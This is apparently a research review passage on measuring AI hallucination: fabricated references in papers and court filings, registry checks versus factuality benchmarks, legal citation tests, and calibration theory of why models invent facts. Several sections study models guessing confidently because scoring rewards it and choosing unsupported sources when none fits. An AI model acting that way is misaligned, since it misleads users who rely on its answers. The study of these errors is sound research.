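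Differing definitions also explain some of the gap. One genuine reference in the *Lancet* audit shortened a long title to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The audit used Haiku to recognise such cases as errors, but Zhao and colleagues' title matching would probably find no match. Authors shortened titles before 2022 too, so the baseline accounts for this unless the habit has become more common. If models garble real titles more often than people do, some of those references would be counted in the excess.

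The *Lancet* method can miss a fabricated reference at several steps. The first comparison may fail to flag it, Haiku may wrongly dismiss the flag, or one of the four databases may contain a record created from someone else's false reference. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too few details of its methods.

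The higher rate is probably closer to the truth, because the students' manual check makes a twentyfold overestimate very unlikely. The *Lancet* figures are still useful as a minimum and for the trend, since both teams found a sharp rise from mid-2024. In the letter's audit, review articles had 57% more fabrications per paper than other types, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), and 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

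### Conference papers

Audits of computer science conferences show the same rise. Sakai and colleagues checked three computational-linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the share was 3.7%. They stopped checking a paper once they found one fabrication, so their data give only a minimum rate per reference. At least 154 of the 177,818 references at EMNLP 2025 were fabricated (0.09%). The true figure is probably higher, because they mostly checked references to papers on arXiv or from the field's own conferences.

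In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) examined accepted papers from three machine-learning conferences and a security conference. They usually classed less than 1% of references as hallucinated, but about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two. They counted a reference to a real paper as hallucinated if its author list was substantially wrong, whereas the title searches in the larger audits would accept it. They used a program called RefChecker, and a tool of that name wrongly flagged about half of the real references in Badalova and Mayr's comparison. However, they had doubtful cases checked again by web search, which should remove many such errors.

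These shares of affected papers are compatible with low rates per reference. If 0.1% of references were fabricated, about 4% of papers with 40 references would contain a fabrication. *Testing Our Foundations*, the computing-education audit, used manual checks and found 17 fabrications in 2.3% of the papers at the field's main conference in 2026, up from three fabrications the year before.

### Court filings: a count without a denominator

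The main source on court filings is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has kept since April 2025. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He says he normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an accusation from the other side isn't enough.

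Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that the database listed 2,203 court matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. These errors would pass an existence check, and would also pass an identity check if the name and number were right. The other 1,270 don't all involve invented cases, because the database also covers false quotations and other AI-generated material. One matter can also include several kinds of error. The entry for Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 New York case, lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones but counts as a single matter.

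Dividing 2,203 by the number of court cases would not give a fabrication rate. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the legal software company Clio tried a similar calculation, dividing about 955 known American matters by 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, and got one in about 41,000. Clio warns that the numerator includes only hallucinations that someone caught, while the denominator includes filings written without AI. The calculation also doesn't count citations, so it can't be compared with the rates for scientific papers.

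A false citation enters the database only if a judge or an opponent notices it, a written decision mentions it, and Charlotin or one of his contacts finds it. Each step is more likely in some courts than in others. Most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025). Yet of the 1,058 American matters in the database by early June 2026, about 720 came from federal courts and 340 from state courts, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Federal litigants are probably not that much more careless, so the difference mostly reflects how much easier federal decisions are to find.

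The same problem affects comparisons between groups of filers. About 60% of those American matters involved people without a lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, found that about 90% of the firms in 114 American matters involving lawyers were solo or small practices. Neither figure shows that these groups are more likely to file fabricated citations, because nobody has compared the figures with each group's share of all filings, or of filings written with AI. Opponents and judges may also check some filers more closely than others.

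The trend is uncertain too. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Charlotin logged 462 matters in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doubts that there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but recent counts are incomplete because decisions take time to find. The database had 712 decisions on 29 December 2025, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). By October 2026 it had 939 from before 2026, about a third more. A similar addition to the third quarter of 2026 would bring it to about 500, above the current figure for the first. The fourth quarter is on course for about 200, and late additions are less likely to make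 up that difference. Judges may also write about false citations less often as such citations become routine.

Measuring the actual rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. Researchers would also need filings from before 2023 for comparison. Liu and colleagues found that lawyers made mistakes then too, and CourtListener lacked about 10% of the citations in the older appeals briefs they studied. With a baseline that high, an increase of 0.3 percentage points, similar to the excess on PubMed Central, would be easy to miss. A small change in how often lawyers cite unpublished opinions by Westlaw number could produce the same increase. Checking the unmatched citations in Westlaw would lower the baseline, but at commercial prices it would be expensive for a sample large enough to measure a rate below 1%.

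## What do registry tests show that open-ended factuality benchmarks miss, and the reverse?

Registry tests are better for measuring how often a model makes something up, while open-ended factuality benchmarks better capture how often it is wrong. These rates can be very different for the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 Thai statute sections it cited from memory, but its scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a set of factual questions, imply that it got about 22% of them wrong. Part of the gap arises because the model chose which sections to cite, whereas the people who built the benchmark kept questions that models find hard.

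### Short questions with one answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* how they built it. One person wrote each question and its answer, and a second person answered it independently. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers agreed and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong. When a model takes the test, another language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

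The headline result is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, this works out as

F = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*)

An extra guess adds 1 to the F-score's denominator, and 2 to its numerator if the guess is right. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the score rewards guessing, and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

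They also estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, based on a third person's answers to 1,000 of them. The grading model marked 56 of those answers incorrect. It was wrong about 15, the person had made mistakes on 13, and the other 28 were due to problems with the question or its reference answer. For instance, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

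Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set down to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model's knowledge of one narrow subject counted many times. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they compared sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and dropped 145 (12%) that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. This is much higher than 3%, probably because they had deliberately kept questions that three leading models all got wrong. A good model will tend to "fail" a question whose reference answer is wrong, so selecting for difficulty also selects for errors in the answer key.

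In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on the new version of SimpleQA with an F-score of 55.6, and GPT-5 scored 52.3. Models with search tools scored almost perfectly, so SimpleQA measures memory, as a closed-book citation test does.

### Long answers split into claims

A model's answer to a real question is often several paragraphs long and contains dozens of claims. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to split a biography into single facts, then reports the share that Wikipedia supports. LongFact, which Google DeepMind researchers released in 2024, is a set of prompts that call for long answers on many subjects. Its companion program also splits the answers into single facts, but checks them with Google searches.

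Counting only the share of supported facts would favour a model that writes one safe sentence, so LongFact also rewards length. Suppose an answer has *S* supported facts and *U* unsupported ones, and *K* is the number of facts a reader would want. Then precision is *S* / (*S* + *U*), recall is *S* / *K*, capped at 1, and the score is their harmonic mean. With 40 supported facts, 10 unsupported ones and a *K* of 64, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.63 and the score is 0.70.

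Every step of this involves judgement. "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911 for her work on radium" could be two facts or four, and the choice changes the denominator. The program must then generate search queries and classify whether the results support the statement. References are easier to count, because a bibliography has a definite number of entries. Wei and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones, so SimpleQA can't simply replace long-form tests.

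### Subtracting points for wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. A program wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades the response as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*), and the main score is

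100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

A model that declined every question would score zero. In November 2025 that would have placed it fourth out of 36 models, since only three scored above zero.

Newer models do much better. For the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads that version with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable gets the most questions right (68%), so its score of 46 means it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini's published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and declines or partly answers the rest.

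Whether Fable or Gemini is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable scores higher if the penalty is less than about half the credit for a right answer. If the penalty is nine times the credit, an example Wei and colleagues use, Gemini's score is still positive and Fable's is far below zero.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*). For Fable this is about 22 / 32, or 69%. Like the Misleading Answer Rate in LegalCiteBench, it covers only the questions the model didn't get right, so it doesn't mean 69% of Fable's answers are false.

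Fable's results, which Artificial Analysis labels "Default Fallback", may also include answers from another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks in its general index went to Claude Opus 4.8, and it counted those responses in the score.

### Does a lookup remove the need for a judge?

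Most open-ended benchmarks use one language model to grade another, and the graders are usually right. Wei and colleagues checked 300 SimpleQA responses by hand and disagreed with their grader on only two. To find harder cases, Haas and colleagues had the same grader mark each response ten times, then read the responses whose marks varied most. The grader had trouble with half-refusals, answers that corrected a detail of the question, and approximate numbers. It also marked a model wrong for saying that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, when the reference answer was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues fixed such cases by adding an acceptable range to each numerical answer.

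Using a different grader can also change the results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer grading model in August, most models' scores on its general index changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. These small changes are reassuring, but an index that averages several tests can hide larger changes in one of them.

A package lookup avoids these problems, since PyPI either lists the name or doesn't, and anyone can repeat the query. But checking references to papers and cases often still involves a language model as judge. Topaz and colleagues used one to screen mismatched references, and LegalCiteBench uses one to extract and match citations. A lookup can also be wrong without any judge, as Churilov found when he removed a fifth of the names he had first counted as invented. The main advantage of a lookup is that its errors are easier to trace, because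 each one comes from a particular record, string or matching rule that another researcher can inspect.

An open-ended benchmark doesn't need a judge if its questions are multiple choice, but then the model can't invent anything, because it has to choose from the answers given. Exact matching would also replace the judge for many dates and numbers, which make up nearly half of SimpleQA's answers, though someone would still have to write the answer key.

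### Rare errors, and a baseline from before ChatGPT

In a registry test, the model or the author supplies the items and the registry supplies the labels, so each additional reference takes very little work to check. This is how Zhao and colleagues could audit 111 million references. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 questions, which is plenty for comparing models that get half of them wrong, but a sample of that size would be far too small for studying published papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate a fabrication rate of 0.27% for PubMed Central, so 1,000 references would contain about three fabrications, too few to tell whether the rate had doubled since the year before.

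Open-ended benchmarks could grow too. The program behind AA-Omniscience can produce new questions from new sources and needs people only for review, and long answers supply thousands of claims to check. But when errors are rare, the checker's false alarms could outnumber them. Registry audits have the same problem, but they can correct for it by subtracting the failure rate of references from before ChatGPT.

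In principle, researchers could also use such a baseline for factual claims, by running the same checker on a random sample of claims from papers published in 2021 and another from 2025. This would show whether published writing has become less accurate overall, which would be more informative than a count of invented references. But the checker would need to make mistakes at nearly the same rate in both years, and it might not, because the web has had longer to accumulate evidence about the older claims. Obscure references have the same problem, but it would probably be worse for claims, since a new finding may have no source besides the paper that reports it.

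SimpleQA has a different kind of human comparison. The third person, who looked up sources, got 94.4% of the 1,000 questions right according to the grader. This helps in judging how hard the questions are, but it doesn't measure how often people put false statements in their own writing.

### Following one false item

An invented title or package name is a specific string that people can search for. This let Churilov find 104 package names that five models all invented, and check which ones someone later registered. It also let aarontay trace one non-existent paper through 43 citations. A wrong answer to a quiz question is harder to trace. If two models wrongly say that a town was founded in 1816, they may have learned the error from the same page or guessed the same year, and a web search for "1816" won't show which.

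Researchers can still test whether a model repeats its wrong answers. Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times and found that a model's most frequent answers were more likely to be right. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions in several formats, for example with the options reordered. On Med-HALT, a medical test, accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point, yet the models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models had similar accuracy but mostly repeated the same errors.

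In their example, a pregnant woman may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options, while the version trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary accuracy score counts each as one wrong answer, but asking again could reveal only the first model's error. Spracklen and colleagues found the same split in invented package names, some of which reappeared on every repeat and some never.

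These were mostly small, older open models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the method would work on any multiple-choice benchmark and need only a few extra runs. Open-ended benchmarks can therefore show whether an error persists within a model, while registry tests are more useful for tracing where an error came from and where it spread.

### Invented, or wrong about something real?

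One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. SimpleQA would mark a model wrong whether it named Virgil van Dijk, Weghorst's real teammate, or made up a player. A fabrication rate would count only the made-up player.

Some benchmarks restrict their questions to narrow down the cause of an error. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which a model has probably seen in training, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a failure of recall than a gap in the training data. *HalluLens* (2025) draws a related distinction and describes SimpleQA as a test of factuality, meaning truth about the world. Neither the restriction nor the distinction shows whether a wrong answer names something real. Researchers can also ask about things that don't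 exist and count how often a model answers as if they did. Like putting false package names in a prompt, this tests whether the model notices something that someone else invented.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating invented sources from misapplied ones without a registry. This benchmark for legal research agents has 3,414 questions on Chinese law and 27 categories of error, including one for non-existent statutes or cases and another for real sources applied wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a checklist for each question, legal experts corrected it, and a judging model used the checklist to examine both the answer and the steps that led to it.

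The agents made at least one error in 89.0% to 98.7% of runs. These figures are weak evidence about everyday use, partly because the researchers kept questions with fixed answers only if six other models had failed them on all four attempts. Still, the error categories show that an open-ended benchmark with a detailed enough rubric can distinguish invented sources from misused ones. A statute database could label the non-existent sources with less effort, leaving the judge to decide how the agent used the real ones.

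### Real sources that do not support the claim

Registry tests can't detect support errors, in which the source exists and the reference describes it correctly but the source doesn't back up the claim. This is a major limitation, since in 42% of the court matters in Charlotin's database, someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

LePhantomCite, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests whether AI systems can find such errors along with invented cases. It has 1,300 entries containing 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty. A thousand entries are excerpts from real appeals briefs, half of which contain planted errors. The other 300 are the models' statements about holdings from the study by Dahl and colleagues. The systems, called agents, could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions before deciding which passages to flag. They found these shares of each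 type of error:

| Type of error | Number in dataset | GPT-5, % found | Gemini 2.5 Flash, % found | Qwen3-8B, % found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 58.1 |
| Wrong case name | 189 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 49.1 |
| Altered quotation | 167 | 95.2 | 78.6 | 31.0 |
| Misstated holding | 416 | 83.2 | 60.3 | 45.8 |
| Wrong page | 177 | 52.8 | 18.9 | 18.9 |

The two types that a registry can detect were easiest for GPT-5 and Gemini. But the perfect scores on non-existent citations are less impressive than they look, because the researchers planted citations to reporters that don't exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". CourtListener's citation lookup has a separate code for this fault. An invented citation with a real reporter and a plausible volume would be a harder test.

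GPT-5 found 84.4% of all the errors, including 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged matched a known error. Its F1 score, which combines the overall detection rate with the share of correct flags, was 55.0%. In a May 2026 draft, Liu and colleagues had reported that it found 82.8% of all the errors, with an F1 score of 60.5%, but only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers. Both page-number figures are rough, because the test portion of the current dataset has only about 53 errors of that type. Even so, the difference between them is too large to be plausibly due to chance alone, which suggests that the result is sensitive to details of the data or the agent's set-up.

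The best overall system was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. It found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were right, for an F1 score of 68.8%. The share of correct flags would be lower on ordinary filings, where faulty citations are rarer than in LePhantomCite, which has about one in four. If one citation in 40 were faulty and the agent flagged sound citations at the same rate, only about a fifth of its flags would be right.

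Support checks also take much more work than existence checks. Looking up a citation takes one query. The GPT-5 agent averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, or more than four per citation, and reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts. The longest brief collected has over 1,000 citations, so checking them all at that rate would take more than 4,000 steps. Some checks would still fail, since a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

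### When none of the answers is right

In LePhantomCite, the agent has to find someone else's error, whereas Demir tested whether models make support errors themselves when the right answer isn't available. He used the test portion of the CaseHOLD dataset, which has 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings the court gave for it. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 passages replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

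When no holding was right, the six generative models still picked one between 37.8% and 85.6% of the time:

| Model | Correct on the original test, % | Picked a holding when none was right, % | Chose "none" when a holding was right, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6 | 61.6 | 7.0 |
| Mistral Small | 70.9 | 65.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6 | 67.1 | 2.8 |
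| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 85.6 | 2.1 |

An ordinary accuracy score would not have predicted these results. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM 5.3 Flash did about equally well on the original test, but Haiku was much more likely to pick a holding when none was right. A registry check would not have caught the errors either, because every case in the test is real and correctly cited, and the models were wrong only about what the cases decided.

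Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the passages that had no right one, but it also chose "none" in 26.2% of the passages that did. Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if the decision model pplx-decider agreed, wrong holdings fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages, and the share of correct answers barely changed. However, a person would have to review more passages that did have a right answer (12.7% instead of 3.0%).

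The generative models were mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models might do better. The multiple-choice format may also encourage models to pick an option instead of answering "none", since the wrong options are listed and resemble the right one. On the other hand, the instructions explicitly offered "none" as an answer, which a lawyer's request for a supporting case usually doesn't.

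### Could removing invented references hide other errors?

A registry makes invented references easy to measure, so developers can reduce them by rejecting any citation that fails a lookup or penalising it during training. A model could then avoid failed lookups by recalling more real sources or declining to cite. It could also cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, which would pass the same lookup.

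Demir's results make this last response plausible, because they show that models often choose something close when nothing fits. Systems with search can also make support errors even when they rarely invent references. The research agent InternAgent-1.5 rarely invented a reference but often cited papers from unrelated fields. The legal research tools that Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested retrieved real documents but still gave wrong or unsupported answers.

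None of this shows that the invented references turned into support errors. The same systems might have made just as many support errors without search. There is also some evidence that pressure leads models to abstain instead. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, declined far more questions after Chen, Yin and Zhou told it not to guess at citations.

The percentage of citations with support errors can rise without the model making any new errors. Suppose a model gives 100 citations, of which 80 are sound, 10 are invented and 10 are real but don't support the claim. Deleting the invented ones leaves 90 citations, so the share with support errors rises from 10% to 11%, though there are still only 10 of them. If the model instead replaces the 10 invented citations with real ones, half of which support the claim, the fabrication rate falls from 10% to zero and support errors rise from 10 to 15. Some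 errors really have shifted from fabrication to support in this case, but the document is still better because the total number of bad citations falls from 20 to 15.

Whether that helps the reader depends on how hard the remaining errors are to find. A lawyer can identify an invented case in a minute, but may have to read a whole opinion to learn that a real one doesn't support the argument. If the second check takes ten times as long, replacing ten invented cases with five real ones that don't support the argument could make the document take longer to check.

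To measure the shift, researchers could give a model the same prompts with and without a registry filter and have experts read the sources it cites. They should count supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals per prompt, because removing a citation changes any per-citation rate. They could start with the experiment on urlhealth, the link checker by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, in which GPT-5.1 used the tool to replace most of its broken links. Reading the replacement pages would show how many support the sentences that cite them.

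## Do the results hold in domains without a registry?

A model's fabrication rate on references is a poor guide to how often it gets other things wrong. Model rankings hold up better across domains, though one model came last in a test of scholarly references and first in a test of package names. Detectors trained on one kind of error usually fail on others. Asking the model again and comparing its answers is simpler, and has worked on both references and ordinary facts.

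### Facts that occur only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model that predicts text well will invent some facts even if all its training text is true. The proof covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules.

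The proof relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the facts it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration.

If 10% of the facts in new text never appeared in the training text, a calibrated model has to assign about 10% of its probability to unseen statements. It can't separate the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 10% goes to falsehoods.

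Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates their share. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. Likewise, the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text estimates the share of facts in new text that the model has never seen. With a probability of at least 99%:

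hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *M* is the share of facts that occur once, *F* the number of true facts, *H* the number of plausible falsehoods of the same kind, and *n* the number of training documents. For most arbitrary facts, the last two terms in the formula are tiny. If half the posts about people's lunches occur only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

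Authors want people to find their work, so even an uncited paper usually appears on a CV, a university page and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect few references, apart from very recent ones, to occur only once in training data, and they see "no inherent statistical necessity" for models to invent titles. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model has to store much more than titles.

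This is a problem for the idea of using references as a "model organism", which Kalai himself helped to propose. If models invent paper titles because they store real ones badly, but invent what someone had for lunch because that information was never in their training data, studying the first may not explain the second.

However, the assumption that references are repeated in training text holds better for titles than for other details. Page numbers and DOIs rarely appear outside reference lists, and an obscure trial-court ruling may be mentioned in only one document. Companies also remove duplicates from their training text. Some references in registry tests may therefore be facts that appear only once in that text.

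Kalai and Vempala also give a version of the bound for several types of fact, where each type has its own miscalibration and its own share of facts that appear only once in the training data. The same model could have to invent half of its statements about what people ate for lunch but hardly any of the paper titles it gives. So the theory gives no reason to expect a rate measured on one type of fact to hold for another.

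The bound also requires falsehoods to greatly outnumber facts. This is true of DOIs, but nearly every patent number up to the latest one is real, so the bound doesn't apply to patent numbers alone. It does apply to a patent number paired with a title, because most such pairs are false. The bound also assumes that the model has no basis for rating one unseen fact as more likely than another. *Innovation* (2026) points out that when this assumption is relaxed, a large enough training set can make the bound vacuous.

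Finally, the bound applies to a model that has only been trained to predict text. Developers train chatbots further, which can reduce both calibration and hallucination. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately produced this trade-off by shifting a model's probability towards facts it had learned well. The chatbots in registry tests could therefore hallucinate less often than the bound.

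### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to errors in general. Any language model can double as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose someone tests this classifier on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. If the model is well calibrated and falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, then approximately:

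share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong

A model that misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it writes them itself. The earlier result follows as a special case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

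*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the bound for questions that the model may also answer with "I don't know". This version subtracts two divided by the number of possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the subtraction lowers the bound by only about half a percentage point. A yes-or-no question has one wrong answer, so the bound falls far below zero and is uninformative. The prediction is therefore most informative for arbitrary identifiers, which have a huge number of wrong alternatives, and least informative for simple claims.

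They too expect few references to occur only once in the training text, and say the theory doesn't rule out another cause for invented ones. One possible cause they suggest is that neural networks store titles poorly, much as networks that read text as tokens are poor at counting the letters in a word. A database built from the same text would store titles better.

The two papers give a separate explanation for why further training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would pick o4-mini. But o4-mini answered more than three quarters of the questions wrongly, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

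This incentive exists with or without a registry, but its strength depends on the chance that a guess is right. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing raises the expected score only when that chance is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 0.1 points, the threshold is about 9%. A model that responded perfectly to that penalty would stop inventing DOIs, which it has almost no chance of guessing, but would still guess at yes-or-no questions. Developers could therefore nearly eliminate fabricated references by changing the scoring, yet see much less improvement in other false claims.

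### Is science the best case?

Zhao and colleagues argue that invented material is probably easiest to find and remove in science, which has good indexes, strong citation norms and several layers of review. They conclude that the problem is probably worse in less structured fields than their figures for papers suggest.

Their argument is about finished documents. It implies that people remove a larger share of fabrications in science than elsewhere, but it doesn't address how often models fabricate things or how much people in other fields rely on models. Science's advantage in removal also looks small. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints survived into the journal versions, so if journals had removed none, the published rate would have been only about a sixth higher.

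Authors' own checks may make a bigger difference. A scientist can look up a suspicious title in a few seconds, while someone writing a market report may need hours to find out whether a statistic is real. But many scientists evidently don't check, so it is hard to say how much worse other fields are.

References may also overstate the problem, because a single wrong digit ruins a DOI, while a model can describe a well-known finding correctly in many different words. Some results fit this argument. GPT-5 invented 50.9% of its references in the test by Xu and colleagues, but *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models get as few as about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, even without search.

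But LongFact's topics are well documented on the web. SimpleQA uses questions chosen to be hard for models, and GPT-5 answered about 44% of them wrongly, judging by the scores that Kalai and colleagues report. The error rate for ordinary claims therefore ranges from about 1% to nearly the rate for references, depending on how obscure the subject is.

### The same models in four domains

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, is the best available comparison because it tests the same models in several domains. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and code. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. In the first three domains, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. A judging model then searches for the source, reads the full text where possible, and checks whether the reference is correct and whether the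 source supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check.

Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for research questions. Subtracting the failed references from all hallucinated claims gives the share in which the reference was fine and only the content was unsupported:

| Model | Hallucinated claims, % | Failed reference, % | Correct reference, unsupported content, % |
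|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 75.3 | 28.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 52.6 | 6.4 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6 | 7.0 | 22.6 |

Without search, both models misreported real papers more often than they gave bad references. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles are repeated across the web, while a paper's details mostly appear only in its full text. If so, counting bad references may underestimate how often a model makes things up.

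Search removed about four fifths of the failed references for both models. It also halved the unsupported claims about real papers for Opus, but hardly changed them for GPT-5.2. Measuring only fabricated references would have missed this difference. At least here, the drop in failed references didn't come with a rise in unsupported claims.

An unsupported claim may be true but missing from the cited paper. The models also couldn't open PDF files, which contain much of the detail. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content checks, in a sample of just over 120 claims. An error of that size could shift the unsupported-content figures by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a rate of over 40%.

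Rates also differ greatly between domains for the same model, as a selection of the models without search shows:

| Model | Law, % | Research, % | Medicine, % | Code, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
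| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |

The code column gives the share of whole responses with an invented package, function or argument, so it isn't comparable with the law, research and medicine columns, which give shares of claims. Even among those three, Opus's rate is nearly twice as high for research as for law, partly because the questions differ. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, while the legal ones include bar exam questions on settled law.

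### Do models keep their rank?

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest fabrication rate of ten models in Naser's audit of scholarly references, but the lowest of five in Churilov's test of package names. A model ranking from one registry doesn't seem to predict even the ranking in another.

Both rankings depend on the measure. Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse than Haiku at Naser's looser matching threshold. In Churilov's test, GPT-5.4-mini had a slightly lower fabrication rate per response than Haiku, but it also refused far more prompts.

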